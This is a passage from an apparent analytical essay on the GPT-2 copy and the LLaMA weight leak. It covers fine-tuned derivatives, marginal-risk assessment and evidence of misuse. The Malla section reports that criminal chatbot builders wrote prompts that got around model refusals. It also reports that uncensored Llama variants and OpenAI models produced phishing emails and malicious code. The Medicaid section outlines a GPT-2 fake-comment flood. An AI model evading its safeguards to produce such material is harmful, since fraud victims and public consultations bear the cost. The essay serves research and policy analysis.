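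This did not settle whether weights can be copyrighted, since GitHub doesn't have to decide who is right. Under its *Guide to Submitting a DMCA Counter Notice*, GitHub waits 10 to 14 days after a user objects, then restores the material unless the copyright owner has gone to court.

Presser's argument was serious. Copyright protects what people create, and a training program had set the billions of numbers in LLaMA automatically. Meta could have replied that its researchers selected the training text and designed the network, and that the file reflects those choices. But it had good reasons to avoid a test case. Presser had never agreed to Meta's licence, so copyright was probably the company's main claim against him and everyone else who got the weights second-hand. A loss in court would have ended that claim against all of them. Critics had also pointed out the irony of Meta claiming copyright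 in a model trained on other people's copyrighted work, and a lawsuit would have drawn more attention to it.

Meta had a stronger claim against the leaker, who had presumably accepted the licence and had left a personal download link in the torrent. Analytics India Magazine noted in the first days after the leak that Meta did not seem to have acted on this. No public report appears to name the leaker or describe a penalty. Meta may have dealt with the matter privately, or the link may have led to a shared account. Either way, anyone who later considered leaking a gated model had no public example of a leaker being punished.

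Meta's takedown notices and licence still gave it some control over businesses, because large hosting sites complied with the notices and a company that built a product on LLaMA risked a lawsuit. Meta had lost control over how hobbyists and criminals used the model.

### What people built in the first month

On 10 March, Georgi Gerganov, a developer in Sofia, released llama.cpp, a free program for running LLaMA on an ordinary laptop. It stores each weight in 4 bits instead of 16, which shrinks the smallest version from about 13.5 gigabytes to 4 and the 13-billion-parameter version to just under 8. In *Large language models are having their Stable Diffusion moment*, the programmer Simon Willison (2023) described running the smaller model on his laptop that night and the larger one the next morning. He had expected to wait years before he could run a GPT-3 class model on his own machine, since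 such models usually needed several processors that cost more than $8,000 each.

Over the next three days, other people got the smallest version working on a Raspberry Pi, a computer the size of a credit card, and on a phone. The Raspberry Pi took about 10 seconds per token and the phone 26, so a 100-token paragraph would have taken about 17 minutes on the Pi and 43 on the phone. That was too slow to be practical, but it showed how little hardware the model needed to run.

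LLaMA still only continued whatever text it was given. On 13 March, Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) at Stanford University published *Alpaca*, a cheap way to make it follow instructions. They started with 175 examples of instructions and good responses written by people. They gave some of these to text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model, and had it write similar ones until they had 52,000, which cost less than $500. Fine-tuning the smallest LLaMA on these examples took three hours on eight processors and cost less than $100.

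The team's five students compared answers from Alpaca and text-davinci-003 without knowing which model had written each one. They preferred Alpaca's 90 times and OpenAI's 89 times. This is weak evidence, because five people were judging their own model, and only on single requests. The team also found that Alpaca invented facts more often than OpenAI's model. For example, it wrongly named Dar es Salaam as the capital of Tanzania. Still, the team had turned a model that only continued text into one that usually did what people asked, for $600.

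The team treated Alpaca cautiously. It banned commercial use, partly because of Meta's licence and partly because OpenAI's terms forbid using its output to build competing models. It asked Meta for guidance before publishing Alpaca's weights, and it put a content filter on the public demo. On 21 March, it closed the demo because of hosting costs and the weakness of the filter, according to The Stanford Daily's *How Stanford researchers attempted to make a new ChatGPT* (2023). But the team had already published its 52,000 examples and its method, so anyone with LLaMA could make an Alpaca for under $100. In 2019, the Grover team had also withheld its largest model and published the code, but repeating Grover's training cost about $25,000. By 2 April, more than 2,400 people had made their own copies of Alpaca's code.

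Vicuna followed on 30 March. Students and professors from five universities fine-tuned LLaMA on about 70,000 ChatGPT conversations that users had posted online. LMSYS's *Vicuna* (2023) reports a training cost of about $300 for the 13-billion-parameter version and $140 for the smallest. The team had GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, grade answers to 80 questions, and Vicuna scored 638 points to ChatGPT's 693. The team called this test "fun and non-scientific" and noted that GPT-4 was not a good judge of answers about code and mathematics.

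All this was cheap because Meta had already paid to train the base models. The processor-hours in the table come from LMSYS and from Taori and colleagues. The dollar figures for Meta's models assume that processors rented for $2 an hour, the price Presser quoted at the time, and leave out salaries and failed attempts.

| Training run | Processor-hours | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's LLaMA, 7 billion parameters | 82,000 | $164,000 |
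| Turning it into Alpaca | 24 | under $100, plus under $500 for data |
| Meta's LLaMA, 13 billion parameters | 135,000 | $270,000 |
| Turning it into Vicuna | about 190 | $300 |

Tatsunori Hashimoto, who helped develop Alpaca, told The Stanford Daily that much of its performance came from LLaMA and that the underlying model was still the bottleneck. A well-funded group, though not a hobbyist with $300, could have trained a substitute from Meta's paper.

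### How much of this needed the leak

Alpaca probably didn't need the leak. Its makers were the kind of university researchers Meta had in mind. They thanked Meta for releasing LLaMA, kept to the licence, and asked permission before going further. Douwe Kiela, an adjunct professor at Stanford, told the student newspaper that the race to fine-tune LLaMA began as soon as the model came out, and any approved laboratory could have joined it. The Vicuna team was in a similar position and also accepted the licence's terms. Without the 4chan post, both projects would probably still have come out about when they did.

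Without the leak, though, their audience would have been much smaller. To respect Meta's licence, the Vicuna team published only the differences between its weights and LLaMA's, which LMSYS's *FastChat* calls "delta weights". Users had to add these to the original LLaMA weights to get a working model. Approved researchers could do this easily, but everyone else needed the leaked weights, so the leak made a restricted academic release usable by the public.

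Most users of llama.cpp needed the leak too. Gerganov could lawfully publish the program because it was only code and contained none of Meta's weights. But Meta did not offer access to programmers who wanted to try a model at home. So the tinkering on laptops and phones depended largely on the leak, while most of the research that made LLaMA follow instructions did not.

### The senators' letter

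On 6 June 2023, US Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, wrote to Mark Zuckerberg. The two led the Senate's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law. Their letter put the word "leak" in quotation marks, described Meta's release as "unrestrained and permissive", and noted that Meta's chief AI scientist considered open models key to the company's commercial success (Hawley and Blumenthal, 2023).

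The senators asked nine questions and wanted answers by 15 June. Most were about what Meta had done before the release. They asked how many researchers Meta had approved and how it had vetted them, whether it had assessed the risk that the weights would spread beyond those researchers, and whether it had considered giving access through an API or on its own machines. They also asked whether there was a point beyond which Meta would not publish a model, what it had done to track misuse since the leak, and whether it had trained LLaMA on its customers' posts.

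In their letter, the senators compared LLaMA with ChatGPT to show the danger. ChatGPT refused to write a note pretending to be someone's son who needed money, but LLaMA wrote it. The comparison is uneven, because OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to refuse such requests, while LLaMA was a raw model that Meta had not trained to follow instructions or refuse them. Even if Meta had added refusals, people with the weights could have removed them by fine-tuning. The senators' better argument was that OpenAI can correct ChatGPT when it discovers abuse, while Meta could do nothing about copies of LLaMA on other people's computers. They acknowledged that people also misused ChatGPT, and that open models help researchers find flaws and keep a few companies from dominating the field.

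The senators' claim that Meta released LLaMA without restraint ignores the application form and the licence. There is no evidence that Meta wanted the weights to leak, and it spent March trying to remove them. But the senators were right that Meta should have expected a leak. A company that sends the same file to hundreds or thousands of people has to judge the risk as if it were publishing the file, and the senators saw no sign in Meta's public documents about LLaMA that it had done so. Meta's lawyers and policy staff had raised the possibility of misuse internally, but the senators could not have known that.

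Whatever Meta wrote back, its most public response came 33 days after the deadline, when it published a stronger model.

### Llama 2

Meta (2023) announced Llama 2 with Microsoft on 18 July and made it free for research and commercial use. However, Meta did not disclose the training data, and it restricted use by companies with more than 700 million monthly users, which mainly affected its largest rivals. It also published a policy banning criminal and military uses. Confino (2023) reported in *Mark Zuckerberg just made Meta's A.I. models open source* that outside testers had tried to make the model misbehave before its release. Zuckerberg said he published it because more openness would "unlock more progress". Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, had predicted in March that within a few years everyone would see that open-sourcing AI was unwise.

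Meta had gone from a gated, non-commercial release to an open one that allowed most commercial use in 144 days, with the leak in between. The leak may have persuaded Meta's executives to change the policy, but it could not have forced them to. In 2019, a copy of GPT-2 could make it pointless for OpenAI to keep withholding the original. Llama 2, however, was a new set of weights that nobody outside Meta had, and Meta could have sold access to it through an API, as OpenAI did.

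LeCun told Goldman (2024), in *How Mark Zuckerberg has fully rebuilt Meta around Llama*, that demand for the leaked model had surprised him and other leaders. He said developers wrote to him, Zuckerberg and the chief technology officer, urging them to open-source LLaMA because a whole industry could grow on it. The leaders discussed this in weekly calls, and Zuckerberg eventually said, "Okay, we're just going to do it." Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, compared the attempt to restrict access to LLaMA to Swiss cheese.

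The leak plausibly strengthened the case for openness in two ways, one of them commercial. In early May, Patel and Ahmad (2023) published a leaked memo by a Google employee, who spoke only for himself, in *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"*. SiliconANGLE's *Google and OpenAI struggling to keep up with open-source AI* (2023) quotes him as writing that the "one clear winner" was Meta, because outsiders were improving its design for free. Meta stood to lose that advantage if it kept the old licence. Willison had predicted in March that, unless Meta relaxed its terms, LLaMA would end up as a demonstration while developers moved to the first good model they could use freely. With Llama 2, Meta supplied that model itself.

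The leak also weakened the argument for gating. The lawyers and policy staff had feared that Meta would be blamed for misuse of an open model, but two senators blamed Meta after LLaMA leaked, even though the company had gated it. Gating now offered less protection from criticism than it had seemed to in January, and it still deprived Meta of some of the outside help that openness would bring. But the leak also gave opponents of openness an argument. Goldman lists the criticism over Galactica and LLaMA among the reasons Meta's executives had for not opening Llama 2.

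There is also considerable evidence that Meta was moving toward open release before the leak. When Zuckerberg recruited LeCun in 2013, LeCun first asked whether the company would publish its AI research openly, and Zuckerberg told him not to worry. Meta had let anyone download Galactica, and its researchers in Paris had wanted to do the same with LLaMA. Jack Clark, by then a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, wrote just after the leak that Facebook was using openness "to distinguish itself", as CyberScoop reported. Meta also had less to lose from openness than OpenAI because it made its money from advertising, not from selling access to models.

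Zuckerberg's own view before the leak is harder to establish. According to The New York Times, LeCun visited California in January 2023, about six weeks after ChatGPT came out. In a lunch queue, he told Zuckerberg that Meta had to match OpenAI's technology and build an assistant that could act for people online. At dinner, Zuckerberg told him, "I think you're right." The same passage gives LeCun's case for open source, but Zuckerberg seems to have been agreeing about the need to catch up with OpenAI. A few weeks later, Meta restricted access to LLaMA, so Zuckerberg was either undecided about openness or not yet willing to overrule his lawyers.

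LeCun's story should also be discounted somewhat, because he had argued for openness for a decade and told the story after Llama had become a success, when it suited him to say that the public had asked for it. The weekly calls are weaker evidence than they look, because Zuckerberg had already ordered weekly AI meetings in late January, though those were for progress reports. Meta could also have seen the demand without the leak, since more than 100,000 people asked for access. But the applications could not have shown how much people outside the laboratories would build once they had the weights.

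The leaker probably affected when and how widely Meta opened its models more than whether it did. Without the leak, Meta would most likely have openly released a Llama model within a year or two, because its researchers wanted to, its business allowed it, and it was behind its rivals. But an open commercial release as early as July 2023 seems much less likely. The people who favoured restricting access had won at least a compromise in January, and without the leak they could have argued that summer that the compromise was working.

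## What harm followed from either release

The graduates' copy of GPT-2 was public for 75 days before OpenAI published the original. The leaked LLaMA weights were public for 137 days before Meta published Llama 2, a stronger model that almost anyone could download. Most harm caused by the graduates or the leaker would have had to begin in those periods, because afterwards people could get an equal or better model from its maker.

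### What would count as harm

Blaming a misuse on either release requires knowing that someone actually did it, that they used the released weights or a model made from them, and that they could not have done it about as well with another tool. An experiment showing what criminals could do is evidence of risk, but it doesn't meet the first condition. A spammer's use of OpenGPT-2 in September 2019 would not count if OpenAI's own 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, published two days before OpenGPT-2, would have worked as well.

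People had plenty of other language models to use in both periods. In autumn 2019 they could use OpenAI's smaller versions of GPT-2 and, from September, Salesforce's CTRL. In spring 2023 they could use ChatGPT, pay for OpenAI's models through an API, or download BLOOM and EleutherAI's models. None was a perfect substitute for LLaMA, because OpenAI could monitor its customers and cut them off, and the downloadable models were weaker for their size.

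### Marginal risk

Researchers use "marginal risk" to mean the harm that a release adds beyond what existing tools already allow. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) sets out six steps for assessing it. The analyst identifies the threat and who would carry it out, estimates how much of it already happens without open models, and describes the existing defences. The analyst then works out what open models add, how easily people could defend against the addition, and which assumptions the answer rests on.

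Criminals, for example, already send huge numbers of phishing messages, which are fraudulent messages meant to get passwords or money. Email services already filter these messages, whether a person or a model wrote them. If the filters stop nearly all the extra messages that a model writes, the marginal risk is much smaller than the number of messages suggests.

Kapoor and colleagues applied the steps to seven earlier studies of misuse and found only one complete. Neither the study of spear-phishing (messages tailored to one victim) nor the study of disinformation described existing defences or gave evidence of marginal risk. Spear-phishing and disinformation were among the main harms people had predicted from LLaMA and GPT-2. An incomplete study can't show by itself that open models made things worse, though, as Kapoor and colleagues pointed out, it isn't necessarily wrong.

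"On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" assessed the risk that open models add in two cases and reached different conclusions. It concluded that they added little risk in the automated search for software flaws, because attackers already had tools for it and defenders could use the same models. That was in early 2024, when models were far weaker than they are now. For fake sexual images of real people, it concluded that the added risk was considerable, because anyone can adapt an open image model to one person's photographs, the result runs on a laptop or phone, and no one can withdraw it.

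It has limits, several of which Kapoor and colleagues stated. It does not weigh the benefits of a release against the risk, or account for the drawbacks of withholding a model. It covers only risks that somebody has thought of. It can identify where developers and websites need to cooperate but cannot make them do it.

A deeper disagreement is about who bears the burden of proof. Kapoor and colleagues found the evidence of marginal risk insufficient for most misuses, and a company can read that as permission to publish. But a release is irreversible, so a company that publishes and then waits for evidence of harm gets it too late to act. Several of the 25 authors worked for organisations that publish or host open models, including Meta, Hugging Face and EleutherAI. Such organisations gain if their critics have to prove harm, though this does not refute the framework.

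The comparison also depends on what is already public. Once LLaMA is on the internet, a slightly better model adds little, and so does each slightly better model after it, as in OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2. The date of the comparison matters too. Someone assessing LLaMA on the day it leaked would have seen a model that could only continue text. Ten days later, Stanford's Alpaca showed how cheaply it could be trained to follow instructions.

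Despite these problems, there was high-level consensus by January 2025 on judging openness by marginal risk, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025). The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) noted in November 2026 that most evaluations still do not measure a model systematically against existing tools. Even when they do, a comparison at release cannot settle how much harm will follow later. Nobody made such a comparison for GPT-2 or LLaMA at the time, so the harm has to be assessed in retrospect from what people are known to have done.

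### A thousand comments on a Medicaid proposal

In 2019 OpenAI warned that people could use GPT-2 to write misleading news, impersonate others, and produce spam and fake or abusive posts. When it released the full model that November, it said it had found no strong evidence of misuse. The week before, someone trying to prevent harm had given perhaps the most striking demonstration of what GPT-2 could do.

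Max Weiss, a 21-year-old student, had learned while studying advocacy groups how much they valued the periods when US federal agencies invite public comments. He wanted the agencies to understand how easily a program could flood them with comments, according to the Harvard Gazette's *Why an undergrad flooded government websites with bot comments* (2020). He targeted Idaho's proposal to change its part of Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes.

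In *Deepfake Bot Submissions to Federal Public Comment Websites*, Weiss describes downloading 18,896 comments that people had sent about similar proposals in 17 other states, replacing the names of places and governors with Idaho's, and fine-tuning GPT-2 on the result. The model generated 179,034 different comments. Weiss read 2,082 of them and kept 1,001 that were coherent and relevant. Some included invented personal histories, such as 35 years as a social worker in Idaho.

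Between 26 and 30 October, a program on his old laptop submitted the comments one at a time, with random pauses. The website seems to have blocked his address after the first 897, so the program sent the rest through servers in Seattle and Frankfurt. His comments made up 1,001 of the 1,810 the agency received, or 55%.

Weiss then paid people to judge which comments in a random selection of his and other people's were machine-written. He used only the 108 people who could spot the most obvious machine-written comments. They were right 49.63% of the time, no better than chance. Weiss told the agency which comments were his and withdrew them.

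All this happened while the graduates' copy was public and OpenAI was still withholding the original, but Weiss used the smallest GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, which OpenAI had published in February as safe enough to release. The experiment is therefore no evidence of harm from OpenGPT-2, though it is some evidence that OpenAI was withholding the wrong thing. A model one-twelfth the size of the withheld one was good enough to write short comments on a single subject once Weiss had fine-tuned it on suitable examples and discarded the worse half of its output.

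People could flood an agency with fake comments without a language model. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates American telecommunications, received 22 million comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must treat all websites alike. More than 21 million came from programs that swapped words in a template. A sentence with eight slots and three choices for each has 3^8 = 6,561 versions, and longer templates have far more. Researchers could recognise these comments afterwards by their shared structure, but GPT-2 removed that clue. Weiss recommended making each commenter pass a test that is hard for programs, a defence that works whether or not anyone can recognise the text.

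### Clark's second look

Jack Clark, who had defended OpenAI's decision in 2019, revisited it in his newsletter, *Import AI 375* (Clark, 2024). He wrote that all the misuses on OpenAI's list had happened, but mostly with much better systems released far later, and that they had been less significant than he expected. In his view, the most disruptive use of language models so far was one OpenAI had not listed, the mass production of low-grade text by people who mean no particular harm and are responding to the web's financial incentives.

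Clark's explanation was that OpenAI had asked what an evil version of itself would do, but few groups had its skills and resources. He said misuse became common only when companies offered very simple interfaces such as ChatGPT. The quality of the text must have mattered too, because anybody could try OpenGPT-2 in a browser and no wave of misuse followed.

Clark is fairly credible because he was speaking against his own earlier judgement, but he did not count cases, so his account is an impression. He also conceded that OpenAI had run too few experiments in 2019 to support each of its warnings. For instance, it had tested synthetic news stories on readers but had done nothing comparable for impersonation.

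Clark also suspected that if OpenAI had simply published GPT-2, fewer people would have felt driven to prove it wrong by making copies. He named OpenGPT-2, Grover and CTRL as examples. OpenGPT-2 fits, because its creators said they wanted to show that OpenAI's strategy was mistaken. The secrecy had also attracted Leahy. Grover and CTRL fit less well, because the Grover team was studying propaganda and Salesforce, which made CTRL, wanted a generator that users could steer. Still, if Clark is even partly right, OpenAI bears some responsibility for the copies because it withheld the model.

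The falling cost of training also limits how much harm the copy could have done. By a public estimate, GPT-2 cost about $50,000 to train in 2019, and Clark calculated that the same training would cost about $250 by 2024. If the price fell steadily, it fell by about two-thirds a year, so a $50,000 copy in August 2019 would have cost around $17,000 a year later and $6,000 the year after that. Small groups would have been able to train a model of GPT-2's quality anyway, and the graduates brought the date forward by weeks.

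### The dataset that outlasted the copy

When Brown University wrote about OpenWebText in 2023, people were still downloading the graduates' dataset nearly 500,000 times a month, down from the peak in February. No one knows how popular it was earlier, because the graduates kept it on Google Drive and didn't track downloads. Download figures also exaggerate the number of users, since one project may download the same files many times. Even so, a dataset still used this much after four years was a real benefit to research.

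This benefit came from the dataset, however, which the graduates could have published without the model. That would still have made GPT-2 easier to replicate, but each person trying would have needed chips and skill. OpenWebText is therefore a good argument for publishing training text but a poor one for publishing the weights in August 2019.

### Forecasts of a phishing wave

After the LLaMA leak, The Verge quoted Jeffrey Ladish, a cybersecurity researcher, who told people to get ready for "loads of personalized spam and phishing attempts" and called open-sourcing such models a terrible idea. The same article quoted the opposite view from Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who later worked on the marginal-risk framework. They wrote that people had been predicting a wave of malicious use for some time, but that there didn't seem to be any documented cases. They did not count students cheating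 with ChatGPT or websites full of machine-written filler, because the people responsible did not intend harm, so their definition excludes the use that Clark later considered the most disruptive.

Better evidence came seven months later. *Malla* (Lin, Liao and colleagues, 2024), a study from Indiana University Bloomington, examined criminal AI services, or "Mallas", which are chatbots that sellers advertise for writing malicious code, phishing emails and fake websites. The researchers searched 13,353 listings dated from 30 November 2022 to 12 October 2023 on nine underground markets and forums. They found 25 advertisements for 14 services and obtained working samples of nine, two free and seven bought.

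They then searched for suspicious chatbots on two public websites, Poe and FlowGPT, where anyone can build a chatbot on top of an existing model. They sent these chatbots requests that criminals had used in advertisements, and counted a chatbot as malicious if it gave at least one usable answer in three tries. They found 198 malicious projects, 125 on Poe and 73 on FlowGPT.

Both websites listed the model each chatbot used. Of the 198 projects, 174 used OpenAI's GPT-3.5, 6 used GPT-4, and 16 used models from Anthropic. The creators of these chatbots had mostly written prompts that got around the models' refusals. Only two projects used a model whose weights the public could download. This was Pygmalion-13B, which PygmalionAI had made by fine-tuning a Llama model with 13 billion parameters.

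Even those two may not have depended on the leak. Lin and colleagues describe Pygmalion-13B as a refined version of Meta's Llama-13B, but they link to a model called "pygmalion-2-13b". That name suggests a second version built on Llama 2, which Meta had made freely available.

The paid services followed the same pattern. None of the seven whose underlying model the researchers identified ran on the leaked LLaMA. Six used OpenAI models, and the seventh, FreedomGPT, used an "uncensored" version of Llama 2. The researchers identified the model behind four of the services by reading the program's code or the hosting page and its traffic, and behind the other three with a classifier they had trained to recognise each model's style.

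Criminals also had a practical reason to prefer OpenAI's models. The researchers gave the same malicious requests to four models that did not refuse, two from the Llama family and two older ones that OpenAI sold through its API. One of the OpenAI models, Davinci-003, had produced the answers used to train Stanford's Alpaca.

| Model | Malicious code that compiled | Phishing emails that were easy to read | Readable emails that also passed a spam filter | Fake websites that worked in a browser |
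|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pygmalion-13B | 47% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Luna AI Llama2 Uncensored | 17% | 87% | 13% | 0% |
| OpenAI Davinci-002 | 52% | 100% | 67% | 13% |
| OpenAI Davinci-003 | 57% | 93% | 27% | 20% |

All four models wrote fluent phishing emails, but the spam filter caught all of Pygmalion's, largely because they contained an average of about seven words or phrases associated with spam. The marginal-risk framework would predict this for phishing, since the filters already existed and did not depend on who had written the message. OpenAI's models did better than the Llama models on nearly every measure, and their users did not need a graphics card.

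The criminal services' output was generally of modest quality. When 83 people judged phishing emails without seeing the sender, they recognised 78% of those the services had written and 69% of ordinary phishing emails from before GPT-3.5. Of the programs the services wrote to exploit two particular software flaws, 22 compiled but none worked. Lin and colleagues compared the services' output with 71 recent phishing emails and 36,343 phishing web pages and found no close match. That comparison is weak because 71 emails is a tiny sample and a different prompt would have produced different text.

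None of this tests Ladish's forecast exactly, because he predicted personalised messages and the researchers asked for generic ones. The study does show that in the first months after the leak, the criminals that researchers could observe overwhelmingly chose somebody else's API over leaked weights. FlowGPT's users could build on either GPT-3.5 or Pygmalion-13B, and only 2 of its 73 malicious projects used Pygmalion.

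That choice had one advantage for everyone else. When OpenAI retired Davinci-002 and Davinci-003 on 4 January 2024, three of the criminal services stopped working. OpenAI did not retire the models to stop crime, and the services had already run for months. Nobody can withdraw Pygmalion in the same way.

### Sexual role-play

Sexual role-play is the use most directly linked to the leak. The leaker posted the torrent in a 4chan discussion of role-playing with chatbots, and the makers of Pygmalion-13B, which was based on LLaMA, trained it partly on sexual material so that it would play sexual roles. Commercial chatbots were a poor substitute because their makers tried to prevent such use. Hobbyists could already adapt EleutherAI's models, but LLaMA was considerably better.

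It is harder to say who was harmed. An adult who exchanges erotic text with a program on their own computer has no obvious victim, even if Meta would never have approved the application. That would change if the text sexualised children or a real person, or if the user was a child. Lin and colleagues were studying cybercrime and collected no data on this. The evidence therefore shows that the leak made this use easier, but not how much of the use was harmful.

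### ChatBIT

In November 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese researchers had built a military chatbot, ChatBIT, on one of Meta's models. Some of them worked at the Academy of Military Science, the leading research body of the People's Liberation Army (PLA). They wanted ChatBIT to gather and process intelligence from public sources and to answer questions on military subjects. The PLA benefited from the leak only if the researchers used the leaked weights and not Llama 2, which Meta had given away.

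Published reports disagree on which Llama model ChatBIT was built on. Pomfret and Pang, in *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use*, named "the Llama 2 13B" model that Meta released in February 2023, but Meta released the first LLaMA that month and Llama 2 in July. Pakistan Today's version of the same Reuters story has "an earlier Llama 13B" instead. Cheung (2024), in *PRC Adapts Meta's Llama for Military and Security AI Applications*, traced ChatBIT to Llama 2 but cited Meta's February 2023 paper, which is about the first LLaMA.

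ChatBIT is much more likely to have been built on the first generation of LLaMA than on a later one. In the abstract of their Chinese paper, *Large language model-driven open-source intelligence cognition*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) wrote that they had started from LLaMA-13B. They compared ChatBIT with Vicuna-13B, which also descends from the first LLaMA. *Artificial Eyes* (Haver, 2025), a later review of the Chinese military's use of AI, also names Llama 13B as the base model. A small doubt remains because people are careless with model names.

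The researchers may not have needed the leak. Two of the institutions involved were civilian universities, which could have applied to Meta for access, though nobody has reported that they did. The researchers more likely downloaded one of the many copies online.

The project also did not depend on the first LLaMA. The paper appeared in June 2024, eleven months after Llama 2, and other Chinese defence researchers had used the newer model. According to Cheung, a team at the state aircraft maker AVIC used Llama 2 in simulations of radar jamming and improved its score by 25 to 31 percent, and researchers at the arms manufacturer NORINCO were exploring it for simulated battles. Haver judged that the PLA and the defence industry had very likely built intelligence tools on models from Meta, OpenAI and BigScience, and on Chinese models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and others.

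ChatBIT's military value is also doubtful. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned it on about 100,000 records of dialogue, and it beat Vicuna by 1.6 to 3.2 points on four scores that measure how far an answer's wording overlaps with a reference answer. A chatbot trained on military text should beat a general one on military questions, and a small gain in overlap is little evidence that an officer could rely on it. Joelle Pineau of Meta called the 100,000 records "a drop in the ocean", although she had an interest in playing the matter down. Pomfret and Pang could not establish whether anyone had put ChatBIT into service.

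ChatBIT probably did use the leaked weights, but its makers could have used another model by the time they published, and nobody has shown that it did any damage. Meta told Reuters that any use of its models by the PLA was unauthorised and against its policy. The teams that used Llama 2 did so despite the same policy.

### How much the silence is worth

No recorded case clearly meets all the conditions for harm from either release. How reassuring that is depends on how likely investigators would have been to trace such a case to the model behind it.

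If each of n misuses independently had that chance, d, of being traced, the probability that all of them went untraced would be (1 − d)^n. With d at 1%, 100 misuses would all go untraced 37% of the time. Finding none would be strong evidence only against more than about 300 misuses, because 0.99^300 is about 5%. If d is 0.1%, that threshold rises to about 3,000.

There are good reasons to think d is low. A company that runs a model on its own servers can search its logs for abuse, but somebody who runs LLaMA at home leaves no logs with anyone else. Victims cannot help much, because people often fail to recognise machine-written text, as Weiss's readers failed to. Even an investigator who recognises it has to work out which model wrote it. Lin and colleagues trained a classifier to choose among only six models, and it reached 87% precision with code and text that they had generated themselves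 in large quantities.

This also means that the Malla study exaggerates the share of misuse that depended on OpenAI. The researchers found the two Pygmalion projects because a website hosted them and displayed the model's name, but they had no way to find a criminal who had downloaded LLaMA and told no one. They also did not identify the models behind seven of the 14 services, and they never got a sample of five of those. They paid for three of the five and received nothing, and other buyers complained that some were scams. One of the five, WormGPT, took in $28,325 in under two months, so criminals wanted such a tool, but they may not have got a working one.

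The other difficulty is that the leak had few months in which to matter by itself. Lin and colleagues found the first advertisement for a criminal service on 12 April 2023, and the number grew from two to 12 during July and August. By then Llama 2 was out or about to be, and anyone who wanted an unrestricted model had a better one to start from. Attackers have since used much newer open models, but the makers of those models released them deliberately.

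The lack of reported harm is better evidence against large harms than small ones. A few dozen frauds using leaked weights could easily have gone unnoticed. A flood of personalised phishing large enough to justify Ladish's warning should have shown up in complaints, losses or the work of companies that filter email, even if no one could tell which model had written it. Neither release appears to have caused harm on the scale people had feared. LLaMA probably caused some smaller amount of harm. OpenGPT-2 is less likely to have done so, because it was weaker and other public models matched it within a few weeks.

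### Trust in warnings

A release can also do harm by changing how people respond to the next warning, as when Presser cited GPT-2 to defend spreading LLaMA. A false alarm should lower trust in the people who raised it, but a rough calculation suggests that a single one should lower it only slightly.

Suppose a reader thinks a laboratory's warnings are equally likely to be well founded or empty. Suppose also that visible harm follows 30% of well-founded warnings, because many real risks never materialise, and 5% of empty ones. After one release without visible harm, the reader should put the chance that the warnings are well founded at 42%, down from 50%. After three such releases, it should be 29%. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why one false alarm in 2019 was a weak reason to ignore a warning in 2023, and why repeated false alarms would damage a laboratory's credibility.

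The graduates are not mainly to blame for this loss. OpenAI planned to publish GPT-2 within months anyway, and its forecasts would have looked premature with or without a copy. Clark concluded that forecasters need strong evidence for strong claims, and that breaking with custom because of an imagined future provokes a reaction. By 2024 Clark, who had been among those warning about GPT-2, had also grown wary of proposals to license AI developers or make it harder to publish large models, mainly because the warnings had come too early. OpenAI had already conceded that withholding a model does not work for long, but the copy was more persuasive evidence of this.

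### Trust in gated sharing

The LLaMA leak more directly damaged the idea that a company can share weights only with researchers. Kapoor and colleagues cite the leak as their example of why limits on who may use a model are hard to enforce, and conclude that the weights of a model released under such limits may in effect be public. They then divide models into open and closed. If developers think the same way, they will stop considering release to researchers only.

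Biderman had feared the leak would make it harder for people to release models. But four months later Meta opened access to nearly everyone, which left researchers who had been waiting for approval better off.

The harm would be to safety research on a different kind of model, one that is too dangerous to publish but whose internals outside researchers need to examine. A company that would rather not share such a model can now cite the LLaMA leak, and its refusal will sound prudent. No one can count the studies that researchers did not carry out because of such refusals.

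On the other hand, the leak exposed an existing weakness in gated access through a model that seems to have done little damage. Discovering the weakness through a dangerous model would have been far worse. Whether that counts as a benefit depends on what laboratories learned. If they concluded that they should let researchers study the weights on the laboratory's own machines, they learned something useful with little harm done. If they concluded only that outsiders can't be trusted, the leak reduced safety researchers' access.

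## Withholding when open models follow within months (2024 to 2026)

A laboratory that withholds a model gains time only until somebody else publishes one as good. With GPT-2 that took 189 days, and two graduates did it with free chips and another team's code. A hobbyist can now afford to match GPT-2, but matching the best current models costs far more than any hobbyist has. Other companies now do most of the catching up, and several of them routinely publish their weights.

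### What a GPT-2 costs now

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, has retrained GPT-2 several times with programs he wrote to show how such models work. He estimates, in a passage quoted by Willison (2026), that OpenAI trained the original on 32 of Google's TPU chips for a week at $8 an hour each, or about $43,000. That is close to the $50,000 Howard guessed in 2019, which is also what the graduates' copy would have cost at commercial prices.

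The low prices people quote for reproducing GPT-2 are often for smaller models. *Reproducing GPT-2 (124M) in llm.c in 90 minutes for $20* (Willison, 2024) describes a run with Karpathy's program llm.c that produced only the smallest GPT-2, which OpenAI had published when it announced the model. In July 2024 Karpathy used llm.c to train a full-size GPT-2 in 24 hours for $672.

Karpathy's later program, nanochat, was meant to match GPT-2's quality but not its size. In January 2026, it trained a model that equalled the full GPT-2's score on CORE, a combination of 22 tests, in about three hours for about $73. He calculated that the cost of training a model as good as GPT-2 had fallen about 600-fold in seven years, or 2.5-fold a year. By March, contributors to the project had cut the run to two hours, or roughly $48. But a nanochat model of this grade has only about 561 million parameters, according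 to *Training a 3.8B LLM to 0.384 CORE for $998* (Vergnes, 2026).

| Model | Parameters | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 2019 | 1.5 billion | $43,000 |
| llm.c, May 2024 | 124 million | $20 |
| llm.c, July 2024 | 1.5 billion | $672 |
| nanochat, early 2026 | 561 million | $70 |
| Vergnes's model, September 2026 | 3.8 billion | $998 |

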